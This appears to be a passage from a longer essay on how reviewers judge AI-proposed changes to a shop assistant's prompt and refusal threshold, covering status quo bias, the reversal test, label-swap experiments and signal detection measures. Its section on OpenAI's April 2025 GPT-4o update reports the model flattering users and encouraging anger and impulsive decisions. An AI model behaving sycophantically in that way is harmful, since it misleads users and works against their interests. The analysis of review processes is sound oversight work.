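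The shop's old prompt answers 410 queries well and the new one spoils 25 of those, so compatibility is 385/410, or 94%. The new prompt also repairs 40 answers, so the change is worthwhile unless a spoiled answer does more than 40/25 = 1.6 times as much harm as a repaired one does good. The reviewer in the earlier example who counted spoiled answers double might be loss-averse, or might know that support staff have stopped checking the kinds of answer that the new prompt spoils. Giving spoiled answers extra weight is hard to defend for customers who use the assistant once a year and have learned nothing about it.

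Developers can repair an update that introduces new errors instead of rejecting it. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors to the training objective and found that they could often make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, although the last gains in compatibility required larger losses. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried tailoring that penalty to each user, and the results varied widely between users. The shop's reviewer could similarly return the prompt with the 25 spoiled answers attached and ask the agent to fix them.

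### When waiting is worth more than deciding

The break-even rule compares approving a change now with never approving it. Often the reviewer can also wait and decide later, with better information. Keeping that choice open has a value, called option value, which is largest when the shop can't undo the change.

Suppose *B* = 1, *S* = 0.5 and *H* = 3. The break-even probability is 0.875, so a prompt with a probability of 0.89 narrowly qualifies, and approving it is worth about 0.06 on average. Now suppose that a month's trial with a handful of customers would settle whether the prompt is better, and that the delay would use up a tenth of the benefit. The shop would then switch only if the trial succeeded. Waiting is worth

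0.89 × (0.9 − 0.5) ≈ 0.36

In this example, waiting is worth about six times as much as approving at once, although the rule alone would have favoured approval. Waiting is still better until the delay uses up about 44% of the benefit.

But waiting has this value only if someone learns something in the meantime. If a proposal just sits in a queue for a month, it loses the same tenth of its benefit and the probability stays the same. A reviewer has a good case for waiting if a trial is running, but a much weaker one if nothing will have changed by next month.

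A change that is easy to reverse is more worth trying, because the shop can learn from real use and limit the damage. But restoring the old prompt doesn't undo everything. If the AI, using the new prompt, has already told customers they can have refunds, the shop may have to pay them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced this kind of decision in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The measurements were favourable, but some testers had given a vague warning. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the case, doesn't attribute the update to an AI, so the case is relevant to how reviewers should weigh evidence, whoever proposed the change.

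The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model generally did well on the company's own test sets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. They didn't specifically flag sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice, and none of the deployment tests measured it.

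OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick, but it couldn't undo the advice people had already received from ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

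Interactions between the changes may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. A team that tests ten changes separately has tested none of their 45 possible pairs. At the shop, one edit might stop the assistant from asking clarifying questions and another might let it cancel orders. Each edit could pass its own test, but with both in place the assistant could cancel the wrong order. A reviewer has good reason to require a test of the exact combination that will go live, and to ask for a new test if the current prompt has changed since the agent ran the last one.

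Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions. OpenAI also calls the launch the wrong decision. Whether it was wrong on the evidence available beforehand depends on how informative such impressions usually are. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 60% of harmful updates and 20% of good ones. Their unease would divide the odds that an update is good by three, lowering a probability of 0.89 to 0.73, which is below the threshold even for the shop's easily reversible change. If testers felt uneasy equally often about good and harmful updates, their unease should not change the probability.

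OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case how much weight their doubts deserved. The case gives a stronger reason to distrust the trial results, because the trial measured whether users liked the model, and users tend to like a sycophantic model. The favourable results were therefore weak evidence that the update wasn't sycophantic.

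The company has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. This should reduce wrong approvals but will probably cause some wrong rejections, and the company doesn't estimate how many. It also planned an optional early testing phase for interested users, which should cause fewer wrong rejections because it adds evidence while exposing fewer people to a bad update.

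### Can it be rational to prefer something because it exists?

So far, every reason for keeping the current configuration has been about costs or evidence. Some philosophers think there can be a further reason, which would remain even if the new version were certainly better and switching were free.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that some preference for the status quo can be rational even without ordinary reasons such as transition costs and uncertainty. He doesn't treat status quo bias as irrational by definition.

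Nebel begins with theories on which preferences are rational if they fit a person's other preferences and would survive full information and clear thinking. He argues that these theories can't plausibly condemn status quo bias, because a person may know every relevant fact and still prefer what exists. In his view, they can't condemn the preference as arbitrary either, because that would mean nothing about the existing option counts in its favour, and these theories don't recognise reasons of that kind.

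On other theories, reasons come from the things we prefer. Here Nebel relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to wish that he had kept the first ones. Someone who would accept the exchange treats the children as containers of value, when the children themselves are what matters. If that is right, we have a reason to preserve valuable things because they already exist, and a preference based on that reason is rational.

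Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, note that Cohen allowed replacing an existing valuable thing when the gain was large enough, though he thought we should still regret the loss. They also suggest that much of the intuition for keeping a thing comes from our shared history with it, as with a wedding dress, and less from its mere existence.

Other philosophers doubt that the principle is needed. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that Cohen's examples don't favour it over standard views of value, although another example might. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that the principle simply turns status quo bias into a theory. That objection has some force, because people with the bias would find Cohen's examples persuasive whether or not the principle were true. But the objection doesn't show that these people are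 wrong about Job.

For the shop, the best reply is that the principle doesn't protect things like prompts. In a later paper, *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel describes someone who picks up a $10 bill just as another $10 bill flies out of their pocket and into the hands of the stranger who dropped the first. Neither person has anything to regret, because money is valuable only for what it can do. The same is true of a system prompt, so if another prompt serves customers better even after counting every drawback of switching, the shop loses nothing by deleting the old one.

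Nebel makes a similar concession in his first paper. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its classic drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers objected to losing the original, and the company brought it back. Nebel doesn't think Cohen's principle plausibly covers this case, because the original drink wasn't valuable for its own sake. He allows, though, that some people might regard it as part of their culture.

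Some customers could likewise grow fond of an assistant's manner. Changing it would disappoint them, and the shop should include that disappointment in *H* or *S*. An engineer may also be attached to a prompt that took weeks to write, but that attachment doesn't justify giving customers worse answers.

Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* defends the bias differently, suggesting that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That might justify the bias as a rule of thumb when a reviewer knows almost nothing about a proposal. This defence is weaker when the reviewer has test results and can estimate the costs, because applying the rule of thumb would then count the same uncertainty twice.

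Cohen's principle also has the awkward consequence of favouring the new state of affairs once a change has happened. In Nebel's example, All Souls College in Oxford takes in undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. The principle gives us some reason to preserve the new college, provided it still has some value of its own, and no reason to restore the old one. AI configurations change much faster than colleges. On the Saturday after OpenAI finished releasing it, the sycophantic GPT-4o was the current version, so a preference for the current version would have favoured keeping it.

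## What experiment would show that the default itself sways the reviewer?

An experiment that swaps the "current" label between two versions would show whether reviewers favour a version simply because it is current, but nobody appears to have published one on changes to software or AI models. The shop could copy a design from experiments on other kinds of choices.

### Running the label swap

The shop needs two prompts, either of which a sensible reviewer could choose. Prompt A has the line about clarifying questions, while prompt B leaves it out and leads by 15 answers out of 500. Every reviewer reads the same description of each prompt, with the same scores and sample answers. Both descriptions name the same author, since a reviewer who distrusts AI might otherwise mark down only the prompt credited to AI.

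The experimenters then assign reviewers at random to three groups. One group reads that A is running and B is a proposed replacement, and another reads the reverse. The third reads that the assistant hasn't launched yet and the shop has to pick a prompt for it. Everyone sees the prompts in random order and must press either "use A" or "use B", so doing nothing selects neither prompt.

Suppose the reviewers choose as follows:

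| What reviewers read | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| A is current | 60% | 40% |
| Neither is current | 45% | 55% |
| B is current | 30% | 70% |

The label moves choices by 30 percentage points. Without it, 55% of reviewers choose B, but most keep A if A is already running. About 27% of those who would have chosen B (15 of the 55 percentage points) choose A because it is current. The corresponding figure for Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students was 17%.

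The neutral group also shows whether the "current" label increases support for both prompts equally. If 58% of that group had chosen A, labeling A as current would have raised A's share by only two points, while labeling B as current would have raised B's share by 28.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs roughly

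*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling 60% from 45% takes about 170 reviewers per group, or 510 across the three groups. Telling 60% from 30% takes only about 40 per group, so a team that just wants to know whether the label matters could leave out the neutral group and recruit 80 people. If the shop's reviewers were only as easily swayed as Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students, the gap between the two labelled groups would be 17 points, and each group would need about 130 reviewers.

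Few companies have that many reviewers, but each reviewer can judge several pairs with separately assigned labels, as in the Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues. For instance, 51 reviewers judging ten pairs of prompts would give 510 decisions. These provide somewhat less information than decisions from 510 people, because one person's choices tend to resemble one another. A reviewer who sees ten pairs is also more likely to guess what the experiment is about.

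In the Microsoft experiment, some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. They also hadn't registered their analysis in advance. To avoid similar problems, the shop could try the procedure on a few people first and publish its planned analysis before collecting data. It should wait until after the last decision to ask reviewers which prompt was running in each pair, because asking earlier would draw attention to the label.

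### When "current" is useful information

The main objection to this design is that reviewers may sensibly treat the word "current" as evidence of a prompt's quality. Stelmakh and colleagues note that reviewers who saw the rejection notice in their resubmission experiment may similarly have deferred to a group they took to be more experienced.

The experiment could give both prompts the same track record. Reviewers would read that A and B each served half of the shop's customers for three months and drew the same number of complaints, and that one of them has served everyone since Monday. Alternatively, they could read that neither prompt had run before Monday, when a coin toss decided which would go first. A reviewer who believes this can't assume the current prompt won an earlier comparison.

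*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment that used chance in this way. Researchers gave each student either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered everyone a swap. About half the students should have received the gift they liked less, but around 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord point out that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which wouldn't be an error. That defence is weaker for the shop's reviewer, who is supposed to choose for the customers.

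Without random assignment, similar results are harder to interpret. Bostrom and Ord also cite a survey of California electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among households with reliable service, 60.2% preferred their existing combination and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable one that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their existing combination and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one. This resembles a large-scale label swap, but the two groups may have had different needs or may have adapted their homes to the service they had.

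If the shop runs both the ordinary version and the coin-toss version, it can estimate how much of the label's effect comes from information. Suppose 60% of reviewers choose A when A is current and 30% choose it when B is current, but these figures are 50% and 40% when reviewers know that a coin toss decided which was current. The gap falls from 30 points to 10, so about 20 points depend on what reviewers infer from the label. Detecting that fall would take about 185 reviewers in each of the four groups. Detecting the remaining 10-point gap would take about 385 in each of the two coin-toss groups.

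Some of the 20 points may still be bias, because reviewers can read too much into a colleague's choice. The experimenters could tell some reviewers that the colleague tested the current prompt on 500 queries, and others that the colleague typed it in ten minutes on launch day. If the current prompt gains as much support in both groups, reviewers aren't paying much attention to how much evidence was behind the colleague's choice.

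Matching the evidence too closely could also make a real bias disappear. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, Maltz and Romagnoli (2015) found status quo bias when only one option was ambiguous, even if that was the current one, but not when both or neither were. Dislike of ambiguity alone can't explain this, because it would lead people to abandon an ambiguous status quo.

At the shop, the old prompt usually has months of use behind it, while the new one has only a test score. An experiment with perfectly balanced evidence might find nothing even if reviewers were biased in their daily work. The shop should therefore also run a version in which A always has the longer record, whichever prompt is current. Half the reviewers would read that A has run for six months and is still running. The other half would read that A ran for six months until B replaced it yesterday. Both descriptions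 should also say that a coin toss decided whether to keep A or replace it, so that reviewers don't assume B won on merit.

### Making both choices cost the same

Switching costs can easily affect the results of a label swap, as a 2026 experiment shows. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,100 people make choices while talking to a chatbot. They adapted three of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios and used the same three conditions as the shop would: A current, B current or neither.

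In one scenario, people in the neutral condition had offers from a prestigious college on the East Coast and a less prestigious one on the West Coast with a better chance of a permanent job. In the other conditions, they already worked at one college and could "remain" there or "move" to the other. Pilli and Nallur report robust biases across the experiment. But someone who remains avoids moving across the country, so some of the preference for staying may be sensible. Changing the budget in their version of the road-safety scenario imposes no comparable burden.

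The shop could tell reviewers that it is moving to new support software on Monday, so someone will have to spend two hours installing and checking whichever prompt they choose. This would remove most of the difference in work between keeping the old prompt and switching to the new one. Reviewers may not believe the work is equal, so the experimenters should ask afterwards how long each choice would have taken. If reviewers give a higher figure for the new prompt, part of the apparent bias may reflect the extra work they expected.

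Another approach is to ask for ratings, which don't commit anyone to a change. In Bar-Hillel (2004), *Loss Aversion and Status-Quo Label Bias*, respondents rated the attractiveness of various policies and listed their pros and cons. Calling a policy the status quo was enough to make it seem more attractive. The published version, *Loss aversion and status quo label bias*, attributes this to loss aversion. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a decision about an organisation's rules, though a policy is still very different from a system prompt. Respondents could also have counted the trouble of changing policy as a drawback, so ratings don't completely remove its influence.

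The shop can also measure the bias in good answers, the unit used earlier for the credit *s* that a reviewer gives a prompt for being current. The experimenters would vary B's lead on the test at random and find the lead at which reviewers split evenly. If that lead is *L*ᴀ when A is current and *L*ʙ when B is current, then

*s* = (*L*ᴀ − *L*ʙ) / 2

If reviewers split evenly when B leads by 25 answers while A is current, and when B leads by 5 while B is current, then *s* is 10. The midpoint of 15 means reviewers like something about A that the test doesn't measure. A result stated as a number of answers is more useful than a percentage, because the shop can compare it with the real cost of switching.

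A team with few reviewers could use simulated ones, but a study by Pilli and Nallur gives only weak evidence that a model could predict how engineers would choose between two unpublished prompts. They gave models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 each participant's demographic details and conversation, and report that the models reproduced the human biases precisely, though the models differed from one another. However, the original scenarios have been in print since 1988, so the models may have learned how people respond to them.

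### Comparing without labels

A simpler method is to hide which version is current. In a blind paired comparison, judges see two outputs side by side and say which they prefer, without knowing which system produced each.

*Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on how AI companions should use their memories of a user, compared a changed method with a baseline. The researchers took 80 pairs of outputs from each of five models and put the baseline first in exactly half of the pairs. The judges, which were language models, could also answer that they couldn't distinguish the two outputs. The results therefore don't measure human bias, but the procedure would work just as well with people.

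| Judge | Preferred the change | Preferred the baseline | Couldn't distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Pro | 36.5% | 21.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.8% | 28.0% | 21.3% |

Excluding ties, both judges preferred the change about 63% or 64% of the time. But the final decision depends heavily on how ties are handled. Giving every tie to the baseline would keep it in about 64% of GPT-6 Pro's pairs, while giving ties to the change would keep the baseline in only 21%. So the tie rule can reintroduce a default even when the judges are blind.

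Blinding removes any influence from the words "current" and "proposed", and from the author's name. But it can fail if a reviewer recognises the assistant's style from reading its answers every day. The shop can check by asking reviewers to guess which answers came from the current prompt. If they do no better than chance, the blinding has probably worked.

Blinding also hides good reasons for caution. A blind reviewer can't take into account that one prompt has run for six months without an incident, that support staff know its weaknesses, or that replacing it will take two days. The reviewer sees single answers, not how the change would affect someone who has used the assistant for a year.

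*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected users' comments after OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5. One user, writing in Japanese, described the old model as "like a friend of my heart" and asked to have it back. A blind comparison of answers would not detect the loss of that relationship. Other users complained of uneven performance or contradictions, which a blind comparison might well detect. The researchers chose the comments for clarity, so they don't show how common either complaint was.

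The shop could combine both methods by having reviewers judge the answers blind, then showing them the labels and letting them change their decision if they give a reason. "Staff need two days of training" is a reason somebody can check. If reviewers often switch to the current prompt but can't name a drawback or risk of replacing it, they are probably biased towards it.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test can be applied to a single argument, without comparing groups of reviewers. They wrote about human enhancement, where some people thought that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall. To apply the test, one asks these people whether lowering intelligence would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level happens to be better than anything slightly above or below it. If they can't, there is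 reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a setting with many possible values usually has only a few local optima, values where a small move in either direction makes things worse. The current value is unlikely to be one of them unless something put it there.

The test works only for a setting that can go up or down, such as the threshold at which a model refuses a request. Suppose a shop's assistant refuses any customer request that a filter scores above 0.70 on a risk scale from 0 to 1. An agent proposes raising the threshold to 0.75, and the reviewer objects that more harmful requests would get through. When asked about lowering it to 0.65, the reviewer objects that the assistant would turn away more honest customers. Both objections are true, but neither shows that 0.70 is the right balance.

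Some invented figures show what an explanation would require:

| Threshold | Honest requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Total cost if each harmful answer counts as 5 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 120 | 10 | 170 |
| 0.70 (current) | 80 | 16 | 160 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 24 | 175 |

With this weighting, the current threshold is the best of the three, and it remains so as long as a harmful answer is between about 3.1 and 6.7 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A reviewer who thinks the ratio is 5 has met the challenge. One who thinks it is 10 should ask for a threshold of 0.65, and one who thinks it is 2 should accept the agent's proposal.

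A reviewer who rejects 0.75 because they want 0.65 also passes. Bostrom and Ord allow for this in the case of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents too much control over their children. He seems to think parents already have too much control, so he isn't defending the present level.

### Settings that somebody has already tuned

A current value is no coincidence if a systematic search produced it. Bostrom and Ord consider a biological version of this reply. Evolution would have selected against hearts too large or too small for the body, so the present ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best one. The reply depends on several conditions, so they accept it for hearts but not for intelligence. Each of these conditions has a counterpart at the shop.

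If the team tried every threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 last month and 0.70 did best, the reviewer can reject moves in both directions without bias. But the customers must be much the same as they were during the search, because a threshold tuned during a wave of fraud at Christmas may be too strict in March. The relative costs of the two errors must not have changed either, and the search must have been thorough enough to find the best value. A team that adjusts one setting at a time can miss a threshold that works well only with a different prompt.

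The search must also have aimed at what the shop wants. Evolution, for example, favours reproduction, which isn't the same as a good life. If the team chose the threshold that drew the fewest complaints, that threshold may refuse too many honest customers, because many of them leave without complaining.

A reviewer can also meet the challenge without claiming that the current value is best. The reviewer can argue that switching would cost too much. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the United States might be right not to adopt the metric system for this reason. Or the reviewer may suspect that 0.75 is slightly better but fear that it is much worse, in which case the break-even rule applies. Bostrom and Ord's remaining reply, about whether we have reason to create people with better lives, has no obvious counterpart for a threshold.

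A change of judgement after the reversal test doesn't by itself show that bias affected the first judgement, though Bostrom and Ord infer that it does. The question may make people think harder or suggest that the experimenter wants a different answer. The shop could check by asking half its reviewers the reversal question and the rest simply to reconsider. Only a difference between the two groups would be evidence that the reversal question itself had an effect.

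### The double reversal test

A reviewer can escape the reversal test by citing switching costs or risk, so Bostrom and Ord add a second version. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage, and that a safe treatment can raise intelligence by just enough to offset it. Surely people should take the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and because the treatment is permanent, everyone will become more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, so the higher level of intelligence must be better than the original one, and people should have welcomed the treatment even without the poison.

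In the story, the status quo can mean either the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, and these two meanings conflict.

Suppose a fault in the shop's filter adds 0.05 to every risk score. The assistant would start refusing more customers, so the team raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 to keep refusals where they were. A month later the supplier corrects the fault. If the team does nothing, the assistant will now refuse fewer customers than it did originally, which is what the agent had proposed. Should the team go back to 0.70?

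If the reviewer wouldn't restore the old rate of refusals, it is hard to see why they rejected the agent's proposal. If they would, their view is at least consistent. Bostrom and Ord give height as a case where restoring the old level could make sense, because clothes and buildings suit people of the present height and making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit. But consistency doesn't prove that the reviewer is unbiased, because someone irrationally attached to the old rate would also want to restore it.

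The philosopher Christian Weidemann has objected that the double test can obscure transition costs, which may be the real practical question. Suppose changing the threshold takes two days of checks, and the more lenient setting brings a benefit worth one day. Without the fault, the change isn't worth making. With the fault, the team has to make it anyway. Once the fault is gone, keeping 0.75 takes no work, while going back would take another two days. The reviewer can therefore sensibly reject the original proposal and still refuse to reverse the change later. Bostrom and Ord hold that the final judgement already takes transition costs into account, but by then the team has already done the work of the first change.

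Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that there is another way to meet its burden of proof. He also thinks they need to modify their description of the test and state the burden more clearly.

Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less informative about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. It would be surprising if 0.70 were better than both 0.69 and 0.71, but not if it were better than both 0.40 and 1.00. The test is most informative about small changes, but these may bring too little benefit to justify two days of checks.

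## What can approval records show about a reviewer's bias?

An organization that can't recruit hundreds of reviewers for an experiment can still use its log of approvals and rejections. With a few additions to the log, it can assess how well a reviewer tells good changes from bad ones and how strict the reviewer is. The main obstacle is that the organization usually learns how a change works out only if someone approved it.

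### The missing outcomes

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of credit scores, which predict whether applicants would default on a loan. A lender sees defaults only among applicants it approved who then took the loan. Likewise, the shop has customer ratings only for the prompts it adopted.

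The shop can't safely assume that a rejected prompt would have done as well as an approved one with the same test score. The reviewer may have rejected it because a colleague in support mentioned a problem with refunds, and nobody recorded the conversation. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same problem with judges' decisions, since judges may know things about a case that aren't in the records.

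One remedy is to run the rejected changes in a test copy of the system that no customer uses. This works well for anything the shop can measure at once, such as speed or the accuracy of an answer. It works less well for conversations. If the assistant asked a clarifying question under the old prompt, the customer's next recorded message answers that question, and it won't make sense if the assistant doesn't ask the question under the new prompt. The shop would need simulated customers or paid testers, who may behave differently from real customers.

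The other remedy is to adopt a small random share of the low-risk changes that the reviewer rejected. Suppose the reviewer rejects 400 prompts in a year and 300 of them could do little damage. The shop picks 30 of these at random and gives each to a few customers for a week. If nine turn out better than the current prompt, the best estimate is that 90 of the 300 were improvements, although the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 144. The trial doesn't cover the 100 riskier rejections.

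The choice has to be random, because if engineers pick the 30 that look most promising, they will overestimate how many improvements the reviewer missed. The reviewer also shouldn't know beforehand which rejections the shop will override, since people may take less care over a decision that doesn't count.

### Proposals of known quality

The shop can avoid the problem by planting proposals whose quality it already knows. It might reuse old prompts that it tested over thousands of conversations, including some that did better than the version they would have replaced and some that did worse. A reviewer who wasn't there for those tests sees the old prompts mixed in with the agent's new proposals, and the software quietly stops any planted prompt from going live.

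To measure a reviewer's bias, an organization needs to plant both good and bad proposals among those the reviewer sees. Anthropic's study with a planted dangerous command measured how often people approved something bad, but a person who refuses everything would get a perfect score on such a test.

Suppose the shop plants 100 better and 100 worse changes, and the reviewer approves 50 of the better ones and 5 of the worse. The reviewer has made 55 errors in 200 decisions. That total depends on both how well the reviewer can tell the changes apart and how sure the reviewer wants to be before approving one. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure the two separately.

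The theory assumes that each change leaves the reviewer with an impression of how good it is. Better changes make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reviewer approves whenever the impression is above some threshold. Write *a* for the share of better changes that the reviewer approves and *b* for the share of worse ones, as in the formula for acceptance rates at the start. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

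*d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*)

*c* = −[*z*(*a*) + *z*(*b*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64.

The first measure, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that better and worse changes make on the reviewer. It is zero for a reviewer who can't tell them apart. The second, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the halfway point between the two averages. The reviewer leans towards rejection if *c* is positive and towards approval if it is negative.

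For the shop's reviewer, *d′* is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64 and *c* is 1.64/2 = 0.82. The reviewer recognises improvements fairly well but clearly leans towards turning them down.

The same calculation applies to Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant, where people who reviewed every action allowed 94.1% of the required actions and 40.4% of the overreaching ones. As a group, their *d′* was about 1.8 and their *c* about −0.66. They were roughly as good at telling the cases apart as the shop's imaginary reviewer, but they leaned the other way. (Pooling people like this is only a rough guide, because they may have had different thresholds.)

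The right remedy for a reviewer who misses improvements depends on whether the cause is a high threshold for approval or a poor ability to tell good changes from bad. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has risen, rather than because they see faults less well, so remedies that would improve their ability don't help. If the shop's reviewer misses half of the improvements because of a high threshold, better displays of the test results may not help much either.

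### How strict should the reviewer be?

To judge whether a *c* of 0.82 is good or bad, the shop has to consider the harm each kind of mistake would do. According to lecture notes from NYU, the best threshold depends on the value of each kind of outcome and on how common each kind of case is.

The break-even probability from earlier was 0.90 when a bad prompt did four times as much harm as a good one did good (*B* = 1, *H* = 4, *S* = 0.5). Put as odds, the reviewer should approve only when the change is at least 9 times as likely to be better as worse. In general the required odds are

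(*H* + *S*) / (*B* − *S*)

On the theory's assumptions, an impression exactly at the threshold is e^(*d′c*) times as likely to come from a better change as from a worse one. If half of all proposals are better, the reviewer should set the threshold where this number equals the required odds, so

best *c* = ln[(*H* + *S*) / (*B* − *S*)] / *d′*

With *H* = 4, the best *c* is ln 9 / 1.64 ≈ 1.34, so the reviewer, at 0.82, is too lenient. If the shop can undo a bad change easily and *H* falls to 1, the required odds are 3 to 1 and the best *c* is about 0.67, so the same reviewer, with the same record, is too strict.

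In this example, though, being too lenient does more harm than being slightly too strict. When *H* is 4, the reviewer is too lenient, and the approvals over the 200 planted changes would be worth 2.5. A reviewer with the best threshold would approve about 30 better changes and one or two worse ones, worth 8.2 in total, so the shop loses most of what it could have gained. When *H* is 1, the reviewer is slightly too strict, and the shop loses almost nothing because the approvals would be worth 17.5 instead of 17.8.

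Both answers also assume that half of the proposals are better. If only a third are, the best values of *c* rise to about 1.76 and 1.09, and the reviewer is too lenient in either case. A reviewer who receives many good plants may come to expect good proposals and become more lenient. *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance* describes an experiment that deliberately created a similar bias in people identifying letters on a noisy screen, by making consonants four times as common as vowels, or the reverse. The shop would do best to plant so few good proposals that the overall mix hardly changes, but collecting 200 decisions will then take a long time.

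With only 200 cases, the standard error of *c* in the example is about 0.12, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.06. That range includes 0.67, so the shop couldn't be confident that its reviewer was too strict even if *H* were 1. The evidence that the reviewer is too lenient when *H* is 4 is stronger, but it rests on five wrong approvals.

If the reviewer had approved none of the worse changes, *z*(0) would be minus infinity and neither measure could be calculated. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of cases in each group. The reviewer's *d′* would then be about 2.58.

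The theory also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the reviewer's impressions of better and worse changes follow normal curves with the same spread. Equal spread is doubtful if worse prompts range from slightly clumsy to disastrous, and the shop can't test for it using approvals and rejections alone. It can if the reviewer rates each proposal on a scale, say from 1 ("certainly worse") to 6 ("certainly better").

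*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) points out that signal detection theory usually treats every wrong approval as equally harmful, though in practice the harm varies. If most of the planted changes are small rewordings, the reviewer's measured bias, *c*, may be accurate for rewordings but no guide to how they would treat a change to the refund rules.

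### Moving the label

A reviewer with a high *c* is strict, but not necessarily because they favour the current version. A person who fears blame, doubts AI work or thinks the test is unreliable would also be strict. A change in *c* when the "current" label moves from one version to the other would point to status quo bias.

Suppose the shop has 200 pairs of prompts, A and B, where B is better in 100 pairs and worse in the other 100. It equalises the track records and the switching work, as in the label-swap experiment, and counts how often reviewers choose B:

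| | B chosen when better | B chosen when worse | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is current | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| B is current | 69 of 100 | 13 of 100 | 1.62 | 0.32 |

The reviewers can tell the prompts apart equally well in both rows, but they need less convincing to choose B when it is already running. The difference in *c* of about 0.5 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The average of the two values, about 0.57, reflects a lean against B that does not depend on the label. Perhaps the B prompts are wordier. If *c* had been 0.82 in both rows, the reviewers would have been just as strict about B without showing any preference for the current version.

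A lean of a given size also changes more decisions when the versions are hard to tell apart. If *c* rises from 0 to 0.5, a reviewer with a *d′* of 1 goes from approving 69% of better changes to approving 50%, while a reviewer with a *d′* of 4 goes only from 98% to 93%. A team that tests its reviewers with obvious cases may therefore find hardly any effect, even if the label has a large effect on the close decisions that make up most of the reviewers' work.

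The shop should show each reviewer each pair only once, not again with the status quo label switched to the other option. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* explains that a person's first answer spoils the second, because somebody who has just chosen A may treat A as the status quo from then on, whatever the label says.

Practice may also weaken the effect. In *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?*, people chose how much of their own health costs to pay, and their starting level of cover influenced their first choice. In the second and third rounds, the differences between groups with different starting levels had the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. If the bias fades with practice, a long series of planted pairs will understate a reviewer's bias on the one important proposal that arrives each month.

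### The costs that a reviewer's decisions imply

If the shop doesn't know *H*, it can work backwards from the reviewer's record to the costs that would make the reviewer's rule the best one, as Green and Daniels did for umpires. With *d′* = 1.64 and *c* = 0.82, the reviewer approves a change when it is at least about 3.9 times as likely to be better as worse, or about 79% likely to be better. If *B* is 1 and *S* is 0.5, this is the best rule when *H* is about 1.4.

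The shop can ask the reviewer whether a bad prompt really does 1.4 times as much harm as a good one does good, which is more useful than discussing whether the reviewer is "too cautious". But the figure depends on what share of proposals the reviewer expects to be better. If the reviewer expects a third rather than half, the same decisions imply that *H* is only about 0.5.

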